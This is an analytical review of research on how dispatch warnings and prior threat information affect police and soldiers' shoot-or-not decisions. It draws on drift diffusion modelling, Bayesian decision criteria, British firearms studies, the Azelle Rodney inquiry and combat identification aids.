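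The warning shifted the drift rate towards shooting by about 0.6 whether the man held a gun or a phone. In Study 3, the shifts were 0.93 for guns and 0.77 for harmless objects. Because the warning shifted the evidence towards "gun" by a similar amount for both kinds of object, sensitivity stayed almost constant while the criterion fell. A loss of perceptual skill would have weakened the evidence from both.

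The starting point was also odd in trials without a warning. Participants began these at 0.590, leaning towards shooting, although only a quarter of the men were armed. With a warning, they began close to neutral, even though three quarters of the men were armed. Someone using the warnings sensibly would have leaned towards shooting after a warning and away from it without one.

### Checking the measurement

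A result this strange could mean that the starting point does not measure a readiness to shoot, or that the fitting procedure estimates it incorrectly. Johnson tested the procedure on 100 simulated experiments with a built-in shift of the starting point towards shooting and a change in drift rate. The procedure found the shift 85% of the time and did not distort the other quantities, so a simple computing fault is unlikely. But the simulated data came from the model itself, so the test cannot show that people decide the way the model assumes.

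Study 2 tested the measure on students, using points instead of warnings. Their starting point was 0.535 when the points favoured shooting and 0.497 when they did not, a shift in the expected direction. The threshold and non-decision time stayed about the same. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the starting point measures a prior bias towards one response.

However, the points changed the drift rate even more than the starting point. For guns it rose from 0.52 when the points favoured restraint to 1.58 when they favoured shooting, and for harmless objects it rose from −1.34 to −0.65. A warning gives the student a reason to believe that a man is holding a gun, whereas a reward of 25 points for shooting armed men does not. Because the points shifted the drift rate anyway, a similar shift after a warning does not prove that a phone looked more like a gun. The student may have had the same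 impression of the phone but given it more weight as a reason to shoot.

Johnson acknowledges the difficulty, since a change in rewards should ideally affect only the starting point, which represents prior bias. He contrasts his result with an experiment by Voss and colleagues (2004), in which people judged whether a grid contained more blue or more orange. Paying more for one colour moved only the starting point. He suggests that people easily lean towards orange because nothing depends on it, but resist leaning towards shooting a man, so the incentive affects how they look at the object instead.

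### Overcorrection and the search for a gun

Johnson and colleagues give a similar explanation in the article. Participants knew that some warnings were false but not how many, and they did not want to shoot unarmed men. Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants therefore held back more than the uncertainty justified. If so, the odd shift should shrink and then reverse as warnings become more reliable. An experiment could test this by varying the share of true warnings.

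Johnson and colleagues also suggest why the correction failed. A warning may change a participant's question from what the man is holding to whether he is holding a gun, and a person looking for a gun will notice whatever resembles one. Several officers and students said that they had tried to ignore the warnings, but their error rates show that they did not succeed. Johnson and colleagues connect this to research on confirmation bias, which has found that people are typically unaware of searching in this way. But they did not record where participants looked, so the change in search remains a hypothesis.

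An experiment reported in the dissertation but left out of the article makes the overcorrection account harder to accept. In one block of 80 trials, 116 students read that the man was armed or that he was unarmed, with no mention of his race. These messages too were right 75% of the time. The students shot 39.3% of unarmed men wrongly described as armed, compared with 19.9% of those correctly described as unarmed. They failed to shoot 40.3% of armed men wrongly described as unarmed, compared with 23.2% of those correctly described as armed.

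The drift rate again depended strongly on the message. The starting point was 0.542 after "armed" and 0.523 after "unarmed", so this time the difference was in the direction common sense would predict. It was small, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.039, and Johnson did not count it as established. If doubts about a warning that is right three times in four make people lean away from shooting, they should have done so here too. The experiments differ in other ways, especially in the explicit "unarmed" message, and one of those differences may explain the change.

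The non-decision times raise another doubt. In Study 1, they were 42 milliseconds shorter for guns after a warning, although correct shots were only 17 milliseconds faster. People may take in an expected object more quickly. Or the model may have attributed too much of the change in speed to non-decision time, with the odd starting point partly compensating for this. There was no such trade-off in Johnson's simulations, but they could not have revealed one that arises only because real decisions depart from the model.

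The starting point's shift in the wrong direction is therefore best treated as unexplained, and it may be peculiar to this task. The shift in drift rate has much better support. It was large in Study 1, Study 3 and the dissertation's extra experiment, and it appeared in officers as well as students in the two studies that included officers.

### The same researchers in a simulator

The simulator experiment with Milwaukee officers, by Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson and Gagnon, used spoken dispatch messages and a realistic handgun, but it did not repeat this test because it did not vary the messages. Its supplement, *Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions*, gives one fixed message for each of the eight scenarios. Only one message mentioned a weapon, in describing an armed robbery the suspect had committed a few days earlier. The researchers varied the suspect's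 race, his behaviour and the object he pulled out, but each scenario kept the same message, so any effect of the message cannot be separated from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

The results are still relevant because they show prior context affecting decisions through the starting point, which is the officers' initial readiness to shoot. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* found that the scenario and the suspect's behaviour influenced decisions most, and that they did so by changing this starting point. In the photograph task, the message mainly affected the drift rate instead.

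The two findings may be compatible. A participant in the photograph task reads one line and then looks at a few empty streets. An officer in the simulator watches and talks to a person for some time. Pleskac and colleagues report that officers took hold of their guns an average of 13.8 seconds into a scene. By the time an object appears, the officer has seen the man curse, run or apologise, and has had time to prepare to shoot. A real dispatch message comes minutes before the encounter and shapes how the officer approaches it, so it could well affect both his readiness and how he interprets the object. No experiment described here has measured the two effects with a realistic warning.

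Race mattered in the photograph task mainly when participants had no prior information. Under that condition, students shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men (23.1% against 18.3%), while officers initially leaned slightly towards shooting Black men but showed no significant difference in errors. Accurate advance information about race removed both effects. In the simulator, officers were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones only when the suspects did not act antagonistically. The researchers traced this difference to the evidence officers gathered once the object was visible.

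### If the warning changes the evidence

If a warning acts mainly through the drift rate, it can influence even an officer who feels no urge to shoot. In Studies 1 and 3, participants leaned less towards shooting at the start of warned trials than at the start of unwarned ones, yet they shot more unarmed men on the warned trials. Telling officers to arrive with an open mind addresses the starting point, which did not cause the extra mistakes.

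Requiring more evidence before firing would prevent mistaken shootings, but a smaller share of them after a warning. With a neutral starting point, a threshold of 1.05 (about the average in Study 1) and that study's drift rates for harmless objects, a person would shoot 10% of unarmed men without a warning and 17% with one. Doubling the threshold would reduce these figures to 1.3% and 4%. The warned person would then make about three times as many mistakes as the unwarned one, up from less than twice as many. The ratio grows because the warning affects every new piece of evidence, whereas a head start towards shooting would matter only at the beginning.

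Even after a false warning, the evidence from a phone or wallet pointed away from shooting, though less strongly (−1.51 compared with −2.07). If the same is true of officers on the street, cover, distance and better light would prevent many false shots even when the dispatcher is wrong. However, the model assumes that useful evidence keeps arriving for as long as the observer looks, and this assumption fails when a man holds an object half hidden behind his leg.

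Officers had stronger drift rates and made fewer errors than students, which gives some support to the training in object recognition that Johnson and colleagues recommend. The comparison cannot show that training caused the difference, since people who are good at the task may be more likely to join the police. The officers' skill did not reduce the proportional effect of a warning, but it made false shots rarer on both kinds of trial, so a false warning did less harm in absolute terms.

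A shifted drift rate also affects what an officer can honestly report afterwards. He might sincerely say that he saw a gun if the warning made a dark phone look more like a pistol, but he might remember an ambiguous shape if the warning only made him give that shape more weight. The model cannot distinguish these possibilities, because both produce the same choices and response times. An experimenter could separate them by asking participants, immediately after some of the photographs, what the man was holding and how sure they were.

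A second observer who has heard the same broadcast may misread the same object in the same way, so his agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who has not heard it would still make mistakes, but a false warning would not cause them.

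## British firearms officers and threatening briefings

Taylor and Johnson both found that a warning of a gun made American officers shoot more unarmed men. In a British study published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Mitchell and Flin (2007) put officers through exercises in a firearms training simulator after either a "threat" or a "neutral" briefing. The briefing, however, had no significant effect on the officers' decisions to shoot.

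"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced the difference between the two briefings. The true difference need not be zero, and how much the result rules out depends on how many officers took part. A standard approximation shows this. If a share p₁ of one group shoots and a share p₂ of the other, the distance between them is

h = 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁

and an experiment with n officers in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if h is at least 2.8 × √(2/n).

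The table applies this to officers who make one decision each. It assumes that 28% shoot after a neutral briefing, as in Taylor's control group. Taylor found a rise to 62% after the gun message. The rise would be to 41% if a threatening briefing multiplied the odds of a shot by 1.8, as the warning did in Johnson's photograph task.

| Officers in each group | Rate after the threat briefing needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a rise to 62% | Chance of detecting a rise to 41% |
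|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 34% | 10% |
| 19 | 72% | 58% | 14% |
| 50 | 55% | 94% | 28% |
| 100 | 47% | over 99% | 50% |
| 200 | 41% | over 99% | 79% |

Simulator studies of working officers are often small. Another British study had 38 participants, enough for two groups of 19. With groups that size, a null result would be only mildly surprising if the effect were as large as Taylor's, and the most likely outcome if it were as large as Johnson's. Giving each officer several exercises would make an effect easier to detect, but extra exercises would help less than the same number of extra officers, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Unless Mitchell and Flin's groups ran into the hundreds, their result is quite compatible with an effect like Johnson's.

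### Officers who asked about the weapon

In *Questions, Preconceptions and Reactions*, a study with 38 participants, Barton, Vrij and Bull (2002) examined what information officers ask for on the way to a firearms incident and whether their questions reveal what they expect to find. The researchers did not give officers a fixed briefing.

All 38 participants were authorised firearms officers, the minority of British police who carry guns, and had served for 12 years on average. Each responded to two scenarios in a life-size video simulator. They most often asked about the suspect's location, movements and description, the support available, the kind of place they were going to, and the suspect's weapon.

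About 18 of the officers (47%) shot the suspect when shooting was difficult to justify. With so few officers, the true rate could be from about 32% to 63%. Barton and colleagues suggest that officers may have shot partly because the scenario was ambiguous, they had to act alone, and they knew that a simulator is not real life. The figure is not directly comparable with Taylor's 28%, because shots that are hard to justify are a broader category than shots at a man holding a phone. Still, experienced firearms officers made many doubtful decisions in the simulator.

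For a second study, the researchers took six transcripts from officers who had either fired or shown restraint and gave them to other officers who knew nothing about the first study. The more questions a transcript contained about the weapon, the more likely these readers were to believe that the suspect would use it against the officers.

This correlation could arise in several ways. Officers who already expect an attack may ask more about the weapon. The answers may also create that expectation, since officers who ask more about a gun hear more about it. Or warier officers may both ask more and shoot sooner. The six transcripts will also differ in many ways besides the number of questions. Researchers could test whether the answers matter by having the controller answer questions about the weapon for a random half of the officers and tell the rest that nothing more is known.

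The readers also judged danger rather than whether to fire. Talk of a weapon may well make officers expect violence without changing what they do when the suspect appears. If so, the study would be compatible with Mitchell and Flin's result.

### Why the British result might differ

One possible reason is the content of the message. Taylor's dispatcher told officers what object the man was holding, so an officer who then saw something dark in his hand already had an idea of what it was. A briefing that merely describes a man as dangerous doesn't help officers identify an object. It might make them more ready to shoot from the start, or more careful in their approach, and these effects could partly cancel out.

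No experiment has compared warnings of a general threat with warnings that name an object. Johnson's warning fell between the two because it called the man "armed" without saying what he was holding, and it still increased false shots. But in that task, "armed" could only mean that the object about to appear was probably a gun.

British firearms officers may also have expected a weapon after the neutral briefing, because their forces send them to incidents where they expect to need guns. American patrol officers sent to a trespass call have much less reason to expect one. If so, the same warning would raise a British officer's expectation of a weapon by less. This is also untested, but researchers could test it by asking officers before the scene how likely they thought a gun was.

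The suspects' movements may also have left less room for doubt. When a man plainly points a pistol, everyone shoots, as Taylor's officers did, so a test with only such scenes would show no effect of the briefing.

The drift diffusion model shows how much this could matter. This example assumes a neutral starting point, a threshold of 1.05, and a warning that shifts the evidence towards shooting by 0.56, as it did for harmless objects in Johnson's Study 1. The other drift rates are invented.

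| Object in the man's hand | Drift rate without a warning | False shots without a warning | False shots with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | −4 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Hard to make out | −1 | 26% | 39% |

The warning is equally strong in both rows. With one decision per officer, an experiment would need about 200 officers in each group to detect the effect for the obscure object and more than 2,000 for the clear one. No experiment has varied both the briefing and the clarity of the movement.

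Specialist training could also protect officers from a misleading briefing. The closest test, Johnson's comparison of officers with students, found no such protection. But he did not test British specialists, and Boulton and Cole (2016) point out in *Adaptive Flexibility* that there has been very little research on British police decisions involving firearms.

Of these explanations, only sample size can be taken seriously without a new experiment. The other two studies that found no rise in mistaken shootings, with conference volunteers and with Las Vegas undergraduates, were also small. If the real effect is moderate and depends on the scene, we would expect a mixture of null results from small studies and positive results from large ones. The British finding therefore gives good reason to doubt that every threatening briefing has an effect as large as the one Taylor found, but it is only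 weak evidence that briefings make no difference.

### The briefing before the shooting of Azelle Rodney

In a real British shooting, the briefing about weapons was right in general but wrong in an important detail. On 30 April 2005, officers in three unmarked cars boxed in a Volkswagen Golf in north London. E7, an officer in the car alongside, fired eight shots in about two seconds and killed Azelle Rodney, a 24-year-old in the back seat of the Golf. *The Report of the Azelle Rodney Inquiry* (Holland, 2013), by the public inquiry's chair, Sir Christopher Holland, traces what the officers had heard.

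Customs investigators had told the Metropolitan Police that an armed gang with access to "machine guns" was about to rob Colombian drug dealers of cocaine in the Edgware area. The detective inspector in tactical command wrote in his log that the men would commit the robbery "with a machine gun". Early that evening, the sergeant in charge of the firearms team went from car to car. By his own account, he told the crews that the suspects were believed to have automatic weapons, wanted another firearm and meant to use them. He said that the threat was greater than usual and that they would have to deal with any interception "robustly".

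"Access to" a machine gun had apparently become possession of one, although the sergeant also said the machine guns might be present. Nobody recorded the briefings, so the exact words cannot be established.

The Golf contained three guns, none of them automatic. A Colt pistol was deactivated and unloaded, and the other two, a converted Baikal pistol and a tiny double-barrelled gun, were wrapped in a rucksack. The briefing was correct that the men had guns but wrong about the type, and E7 could not have known from it whether Rodney would have one in his hand.

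E7 had prepared to face a machine gun. He tried to fit a ballistic shield beside his seat, and when that failed he decided to wear a ballistic helmet. He told the inquiry that he saw Rodney duck down and spring back up, and concluded that Rodney had picked up an automatic weapon. He said that such a gun could fire nine rounds in half a second, so waiting to see it might have been too late.

The expert evidence contradicted this account. E7 fired 0.06 seconds after his car stopped where he could first see through the side window. Even the fastest group in Taylor's muzzle experiment took an average of 0.51 seconds to fire. Nobody can watch a man duck, interpret the movement and pull a trigger in 0.06 seconds, so E7 must have been committed to firing before he had that view. He had seen something through the rear window earlier, but Holland considered those observations inconclusive. In terms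 of the drift diffusion model, this looks more like a starting point very close to the limit for shooting than a misread object, though one case is not enough to establish that.

Holland found that E7 honestly believed there was an automatic weapon within Rodney's reach, but did not believe that Rodney had picked it up and was about to use it. E7 fired to pre-empt its use, regardless of what Rodney did. Holland traced this belief about the weapon to "repetitive, insistent intelligence" and concluded that there was no lawful justification for killing Rodney. In 2005, an Independent Police Complaints Commission investigation had accepted E7's account and held that he acted properly "given the level of perceived threat". A jury acquitted E7 of murder in 2015.

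The case bears on two of the explanations for the British null result. E7 was a specialist from a unit whose members pass a five-day selection, train for months and return for a week's refresher every six weeks. The intelligence still affected him, even though it did not indicate that any particular man was holding a gun. The rest of the team had received the same warning, but none of them fired at a suspect. E7's task was to cover the men in the Golf from a few feet away with his carbine while his colleagues got out, which made him the most exposed to a machine gun and the best placed to shoot. The warning may have affected him so strongly only because of that position.

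Holland did not blame the police for acting on the intelligence. He was impressed by the people who had analysed it, and he called information that proves false despite best efforts an "unhappy but inevitable hazard of policing". The guns the men did have would have justified stopping them anyway. But he said the repeated claim of a machine gun had greatly raised the tension among the officers, and he criticised the commanders for not formally assessing what that threat meant for the stop. An assessment might have led them to choose a different place, or a two-car stop with the covering officer in the car ahead. Instead, they left E7 to cope with his exposed position, and he overreacted.

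In a draft of the report, Holland suggested a rule that an officer covering a car in this way should never fire without seeing a weapon in the suspect's hands. The response was that officers would then always be reacting, and that a suspect might shoot before his gun came into view. Holland accepted that the rule was unworkable but remained concerned. He asked trainers to re-enact a back-seat passenger firing a hidden gun, and to check from the covering officer's seat whether anything visible beforehand could justify shooting first.

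## How far a warning should move the decision

Someone who shoots more readily after a report of a gun may be reasoning well, because if most such reports are true, the person in front of him is probably armed. Acting on a warning is a mistake only if it changes the decision by more than its reliability justifies, and ignoring a reliable warning is also a mistake.

### Bayes' rule and the best decision point

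Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with armed men than with unarmed ones. In the photograph task, half the men were armed, and the word "armed" came before 75% of the armed men and 25% of the unarmed ones. The word therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3, and it raised the odds that a man was armed from 1 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. If the participant then gets a glimpse twice as typical of a phone as of a gun, the odds fall to 1.5, so the man is still more likely than not to be armed.

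A warning that is right three times in four in an experiment would be much less reliable on patrol, even if callers were just as good at telling armed from unarmed men. If one man in 20 were armed, a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the odds that a man is armed from 1/19 to 3/19, a probability of only 14%, so most warnings would be wrong.

Whether to fire also depends on how bad each error is. Shooting has the lower expected cost when

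likelihood ratio of the glimpse > (unarmed ÷ armed) × (cost of a false shot ÷ cost of a missed threat)

where "unarmed ÷ armed" is the ratio among men who get the same message. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, show how to turn this into a criterion. They make the usual assumption that both kinds of target leave impressions with the same spread. If zero is the point halfway between the two averages, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio equals the strength of the impression times sensitivity. It follows that

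best criterion = ln[(unarmed ÷ armed) × (cost of a false shot ÷ cost of a missed threat)] ÷ sensitivity

Because the formula for the best criterion divides by sensitivity, a warning should move the decision much more when the view is poor than when it is good. If the two errors are equally bad and the warning is right 75% of the time, the best criterion is −1.10 at a sensitivity of 1 and −0.27 at a sensitivity of 4.

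Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a criterion can be optimal only for a particular goal. The criterion that produces the fewest errors will produce the least harm only if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

### What the students did with the warning

The students in Johnson and colleagues' Study 3 had a sensitivity of about 1.4 with or without the warning. The table compares their results with those of an imaginary student with the same sensitivity who used the criterion that minimizes errors.

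| Text before the photograph | Criterion | False shots | Missed threats | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Armed": actual students | −0.17 | 29.2% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| "Armed": fewest errors | −0.77 | 52% | 7% | 18% |
| Race and sex only: actual students | +0.23 | 18.5% | 32.9% | 22.1% |
| Race and sex only: fewest errors | +0.82 | 7% | 56% | 19% |

To minimize errors, the students should have lowered their criterion by 1.59 after a warning. They lowered it by 0.40, about a quarter of that amount. Officers in the same study, whose sensitivity was higher, made about 30% of the shift that would have minimized their own errors. By this standard, both groups gave the warning too little weight, although the students' shots at unarmed targets rose by more than half.

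The messages barely improved the students' overall accuracy, because the warning mostly replaced one type of error with the other. The students made errors on 22.4% of trials without any text and on an average of 21.8% of trials with messages.

The ideal student in the table shoots more than half of the unarmed men reported to be armed, because three quarters of all the men reported to be armed really are, and he is trying not to miss them. Compared with the actual students, he makes about 6 more false shots and 9 fewer missed threats per 100 men reported to be armed. That is an improvement only if a false shot is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed threat.

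The calculation uses error rates pooled over many students, and pooling people with different criteria tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is. The best shift would be smaller if sensitivity were higher, but sensitivity would have to be about 5.5 for a shift of 0.40 to be enough. The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong, since phones, wallets and soda cans probably look more varied than handguns. This could change the best criterion, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Treating the two errors as equally bad is reasonable for the task, which told participants whether they were right and gave no points, but not for a real shooting.

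### Why people shift too little

A stronger dislike of shooting unarmed men cannot explain the small shift, because it would raise the criterion both with and without the warning. However the students weighed the two kinds of error, the odds that a man was armed were nine times higher with the warning than without it (3 to 1 compared with 1 to 3). Their two criteria fit odds only about 1.7 times higher, as if the messages were right 57% of the time.

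They might have underestimated how accurate the messages were, since the experimenters said only that the information was generally correct. But the students in Study 2, who knew exactly how many points each response earned, also adjusted too little. In the block that favoured shooting, a correct response to an armed man was worth 50 points more than a wrong one, and a correct response to an unarmed man only 10 points more. The other block reversed these values. To earn the most points, students should have moved their criterion by about 2.9 between the blocks, but they moved it by 0.6, about a fifth of that.

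Psychologists call this conservatism, and it is common in tasks unrelated to guns. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports it in every condition, each with about 200 people, whether they had reason to expect one answer or stood to earn more from it. High stakes do not seem to eliminate it. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants did a "patrol" task in which their memories were of little or no use and one kind of error had serious consequences. A simple rule would have prevented that error, but participants made it at least 25% of the time on average, despite a reprimand after each one. Most kept relying partly on information they knew to be worthless.

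Participants in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* were more conservative when they chose between two answers than when they set the decision point themselves. This is a reason to doubt the theory that people misjudge how often each kind of target occurs, because a mistaken belief about frequencies should have affected both tasks equally. People may instead use a poor rule for choosing, such as probability matching, in which someone who thinks an answer is right 75% of the time gives it 75% of the time instead of always.

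The shortfall also seems to be worst where prior information is most useful. In the experiment in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants' criterion was further from the best one when what they saw had low contrast. If this applies to shooting, an officer with a poor view would use a reliable warning less efficiently than one with a good view, though he could still fire more false shots.

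### If a false shot is worse

Most people would not call the two errors equally bad. Suppose that a false shot is three times worse than a missed threat. After a warning that is right 75% of the time, there is one unarmed man for every three armed ones, so the two ratios cancel out:

ln(1/3 × 3) ÷ 1.43 = 0

In that case, the warning should leave the criterion for shooting neutral. The students' criterion of −0.17 was slightly too low, and a neutral one would have reduced their false shots from 29% to about 24%.

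With errors weighted this way, the students' criterion was much further off when there was no warning. It should have been about +1.64 but was +0.23. Someone who followed the rule would shoot 1% of the unarmed men and fail to shoot 83% of the armed ones. Few police trainers would accept that. Those who wouldn't must either think a missed threat is worse than this ratio implies or object to limiting the choice to firing or doing nothing.

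Even if a warning doesn't justify firing on less evidence, it may justify other options that real officers have, such as taking cover, keeping their distance or calling for help, all of which can give them a better look. If a better look raised sensitivity from 1.43 to 2.5, both error rates would fall from about 24% to 11% at a neutral criterion. Lowering the muzzle, which more than halved false shots among the warned officers in Taylor's second experiment, may work this way.

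### Bias or reasonable trust

In Taylor's first experiment, the dispatch message did not predict what the man would draw, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the best response was to ignore it. The officers could not know this, so they had to rely on what they believed about dispatchers in general.

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, and Inlander reports his view that it undermines the idea that officers can evaluate fast-changing situations objectively. Several participants in the photograph task said they had tried to ignore the warnings, which partly supports him, since an influence people cannot switch off is not a deliberate policy. But if the two kinds of error are equally bad, ignoring those warnings would have been the wrong policy, and an involuntary response to them can still be about the right size or too small.

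Taylor's officers may instead have reasonably trusted dispatch as a usually reliable source. Taylor partly accepts this, since he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect officers to disregard what dispatch tells them. Trusting dispatch could be a good habit in a job where the messages are mostly true, even if it looks like a bias in an experiment where they are random.

The size of the effect gives some idea of how much officers would have to trust the warning to produce it. All of the officers shot the armed man, so one has to assume a sensitivity. If unwarned officers would shoot 98% of armed men in the long run, a gun message that multiplied the odds of a gun by about 10 would be expected to raise false shots from 28% to 62%. If they would shoot 99.9%, the factor is about 26. Both factors are far larger than the students' 1.7.

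Such a large factor could be reasonable, because guns are presumably rare among trespassers whom nobody has reported as armed. If 5% of them had a gun, compared with 65% of those reported to have one, the report would multiply the odds of a gun by 35, and the officers would not have overreacted. If only 27% of the reports were true, the factor would be 7, which would mean the officers did overreact. The 5% is invented, and the 65% comes from data on real police shootings. The 27% is a guess at what that figure would be if the data included calls that end without a shooting.

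### How often reports of a gun are true

The best available figures are in the National Policing Institute's *Origins of officer-involved shootings* (2020), which studied more than 1,000 fatal and nonfatal police shootings between 2015 and 2018, using data from over 50 of the largest police agencies in the United States and Canada. Over half of the shootings with a known origin began with a 911 call, and in 69% of those the caller said that the person had or might have a firearm. The caller was right in 65% of these cases, and investigators found no firearm in the other 35%.

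When callers did not mention a weapon, 36% of the people turned out to have one. That figure includes weapons of every kind, so the share with a gun may be lower. If we take these figures at face value, a report of a gun raised the odds by a factor of 3.3, from 0.56 to 1.86, much less than the ninefold difference in the photograph task.

The institute gives a recent example of each error. In April 2020, a caller in Austin, Texas, told police that a man with a gun might be holding a woman against her will. Eight officers went prepared for an armed man. The man told them, truthfully, that he had no gun, and they shot him dead as he tried to flee. The woman had been free to leave. A month later, police in Phoenix, Arizona, answered a noise complaint that a caller had exaggerated into a physical fight. A man opened the door with a gun in his hand, he and the officers appeared surprised, and the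 police killed him. His girlfriend said they had been playing video games.

All of these cases ended in a shooting, so 65% is probably too high for gun reports in general. Police are more likely to shoot someone who really has a gun, and false reports that end peacefully are not in the data. If a reported man with a gun were five times as likely to be shot as a reported man without one, about 27% of all gun reports would be true. The fivefold difference is a guess, and there seems to be no published figure for all gun calls.

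The next table shows how much this matters. It gives the best criterion for someone with the students' sensitivity of 1.43.

| Share of reported men who are armed | Errors equally bad | False shot 3 times worse | False shot 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.54 | −0.77 | +0.07 |
| 75% | −0.77 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 65% | −0.43 | +0.34 | +1.18 |
| 27% | +0.70 | +1.46 | +2.31 |

If shooting an unarmed man is three times as bad as failing to shoot an armed one, an officer who hears a report that is right 65% of the time should still need somewhat more evidence before shooting than a neutral observer would. But he should need less than he would without the report, because a reported man is more likely to be armed than an unreported one.

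To tell whether officers' response to a warning reflects bias or reasonable trust, researchers would need to follow a large sample of calls, including the many that end without force. For each call, they would record whether the caller reported a gun, whether officers found one, and whether it was in the person's hand when officers arrived. Comparing calls in which a gun was reported with similar calls in which it wasn't would show how much a report changes the odds of a gun. If officers in a simulator responded as though a report changed those odds much more than it does, that would be good evidence of bias. If their response was about right, the remedy would be better information from callers.

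The accuracy of a warning may vary between call centres, or even between call takers. The National Policing Institute notes that protocols exist for questioning callers about active shooters and child abductions but not about an armed person, so the result depends heavily on the call taker's skill. Officers could also count the same report twice, because a reported gun usually raises a call's priority. An officer who hears "gun" and sees a high-priority code may think he has two reasons for alarm when both come from one caller.

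Even a good estimate of how often warnings are accurate might not change what officers do. Harman and colleagues review experiments in which people read about the risks of a choice and then make it repeatedly. At first they give rare outcomes too much weight, as people usually do when they have only a description. After a few rounds of feedback, they largely ignore the description and give rare outcomes too little weight. Harman and colleagues therefore expect that just telling officers the true base rates would be ineffective, and they recommend more training scenes that end well. Nobody has tested this on dispatch messages, but the same reasoning would favour training in which reports of a gun turn out to be false about as often as they do on real calls.

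## Friend-or-unknown devices in simulated infantry combat

Military researchers have tested whether people give prior threat information the weight it deserves using the combat identification aid, a device that shows a soldier whether a target is a friend or unidentified. Devices are well suited to these tests because engineers can measure how often they are wrong, while the accuracy of callers who report a gun is largely guesswork.

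*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes how the friend-or-unknown device for individual soldiers works. An interrogator on the soldier's gun sends a laser query to the target. If the target is a friend, a transponder on his helmet decodes the query and replies. If no reply arrives, the target is "unknown".

The aid can identify friends but not enemies. It gives "unknown" whenever no transponder responds, which happens with enemies and civilians, who carry none, and with friends whose transponders aren't working. A soldier who gets "unknown" has to decide how much that raises the chance that the target is an enemy.

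### What "unknown" is worth

Suppose a soldier queries E enemies, C civilians and F friends, and a share f of the friends' transponders fail to answer. Then

share of "unknown" targets that are enemies = E ÷ (E + C + f × F)

The table applies this to invented groups of 100 people.

| People queried | Transponders that fail | "Unknown" answers | Share that are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 1 in 5 | 60 | 83% |
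| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 1 in 5 | 28 | 36% |
| 10 enemies, 50 friends, 40 civilians | 1 in 5 | 60 | 17% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 1 in 50 | 12 | 85% |

An "unknown" reading from the same device can indicate a probable enemy or a probable non-enemy, depending on who is around. A soldier who learns on a training range that "unknown" targets are enemies 83% of the time would be badly wrong to apply that figure in a village full of civilians. The reading is five times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, but it is equally likely for an enemy and a civilian, so it doesn't help distinguish enemies from civilians.

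Even without civilians, the device's benefit depends on how the soldier uses its answer. In a hypothetical case, a soldier faces 100 enemies and 100 friends, and one transponder in five fails. By sight alone, he shoots 84% of enemies and 16% of friends (a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion). Shooting a friend counts as a false shot.

| Use of the device | Friends shot | Enemies not shot |
|---|---|---|
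| No device | 16 | 16 |
| Holds fire at "friend", ignores "unknown" | 3 | 16 |
| Holds fire at "friend", shifts criterion to make the fewest errors | 8 | 4 |
| Shoots everyone who is "unknown" | 20 | 0 |

A soldier who treats "unknown" as "enemy" shoots more friends than he would without the device. A soldier who ignores "unknown" shoots the fewest friends, but misses as many enemies as he would without the device. If killing a friend is five times as bad as missing an enemy, ignoring "unknown" is exactly right in this example.

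Soldiers who lowered their criterion for shooting when using the device would shoot more civilians. If civilians are as hard to tell from enemies as friends are, a soldier who minimizes the errors in the table would shoot 42% of them, compared with 16% without the device. He lowers his criterion because the device has ruled out most friends, but it doesn't rule out civilians.

Soldiers in a live-fire experiment seem to have behaved most like the soldier who ignores "unknown". In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis, twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. The rifle carried an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, and each effect depended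 on the other. Based on the published statistics, the aid's reliability accounts for about 78% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors, and the goggles for about 43%.

Neither had a significant effect on missed threats. When the aid is perfect and there are only friends and enemies, "unknown" means "enemy", so soldiers who fully used it would have missed no threats. They may have relied on the "friend" answer and otherwise shot as usual. Or they may have missed so few threats without the aid that there was little room to improve, and a test with twelve soldiers could easily have failed to detect a moderate improvement. The aid also caused no practical increase in reaction time, which removes one common objection to having soldiers query a target before shooting.

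### Telling people how reliable the device is

People can rely on an imperfect aid too much, which researchers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. To tell the two apart, a University of Toronto team led by Greg Jamieson compared each participant's criterion with the best one for the device, the mix of targets and the payoffs.

In the invented example above, the best criterion after "unknown" is −0.80 if both errors are equally bad. With a worse device, whose transponders fail half the time, it is −0.35. A participant whose criterion stays at −0.80 with the worse device is over-relying on it, and one whose criterion stays near zero with either device is under-relying on both. This test is stricter than checking whether people follow the aid, because following it can be right or wrong. What counts as over-reliance also depends on the payoffs. A criterion of −0.80 would be serious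 over-reliance for anyone who thinks shooting a friend is five times as bad as missing an enemy.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this method in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (*Human Factors*, 2009) to test whether people rely on the aid more appropriately when they know how reliable it is. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

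This result is more encouraging than that of the photograph task, in which students adjusted too little even when they knew exactly how many points each response earned.

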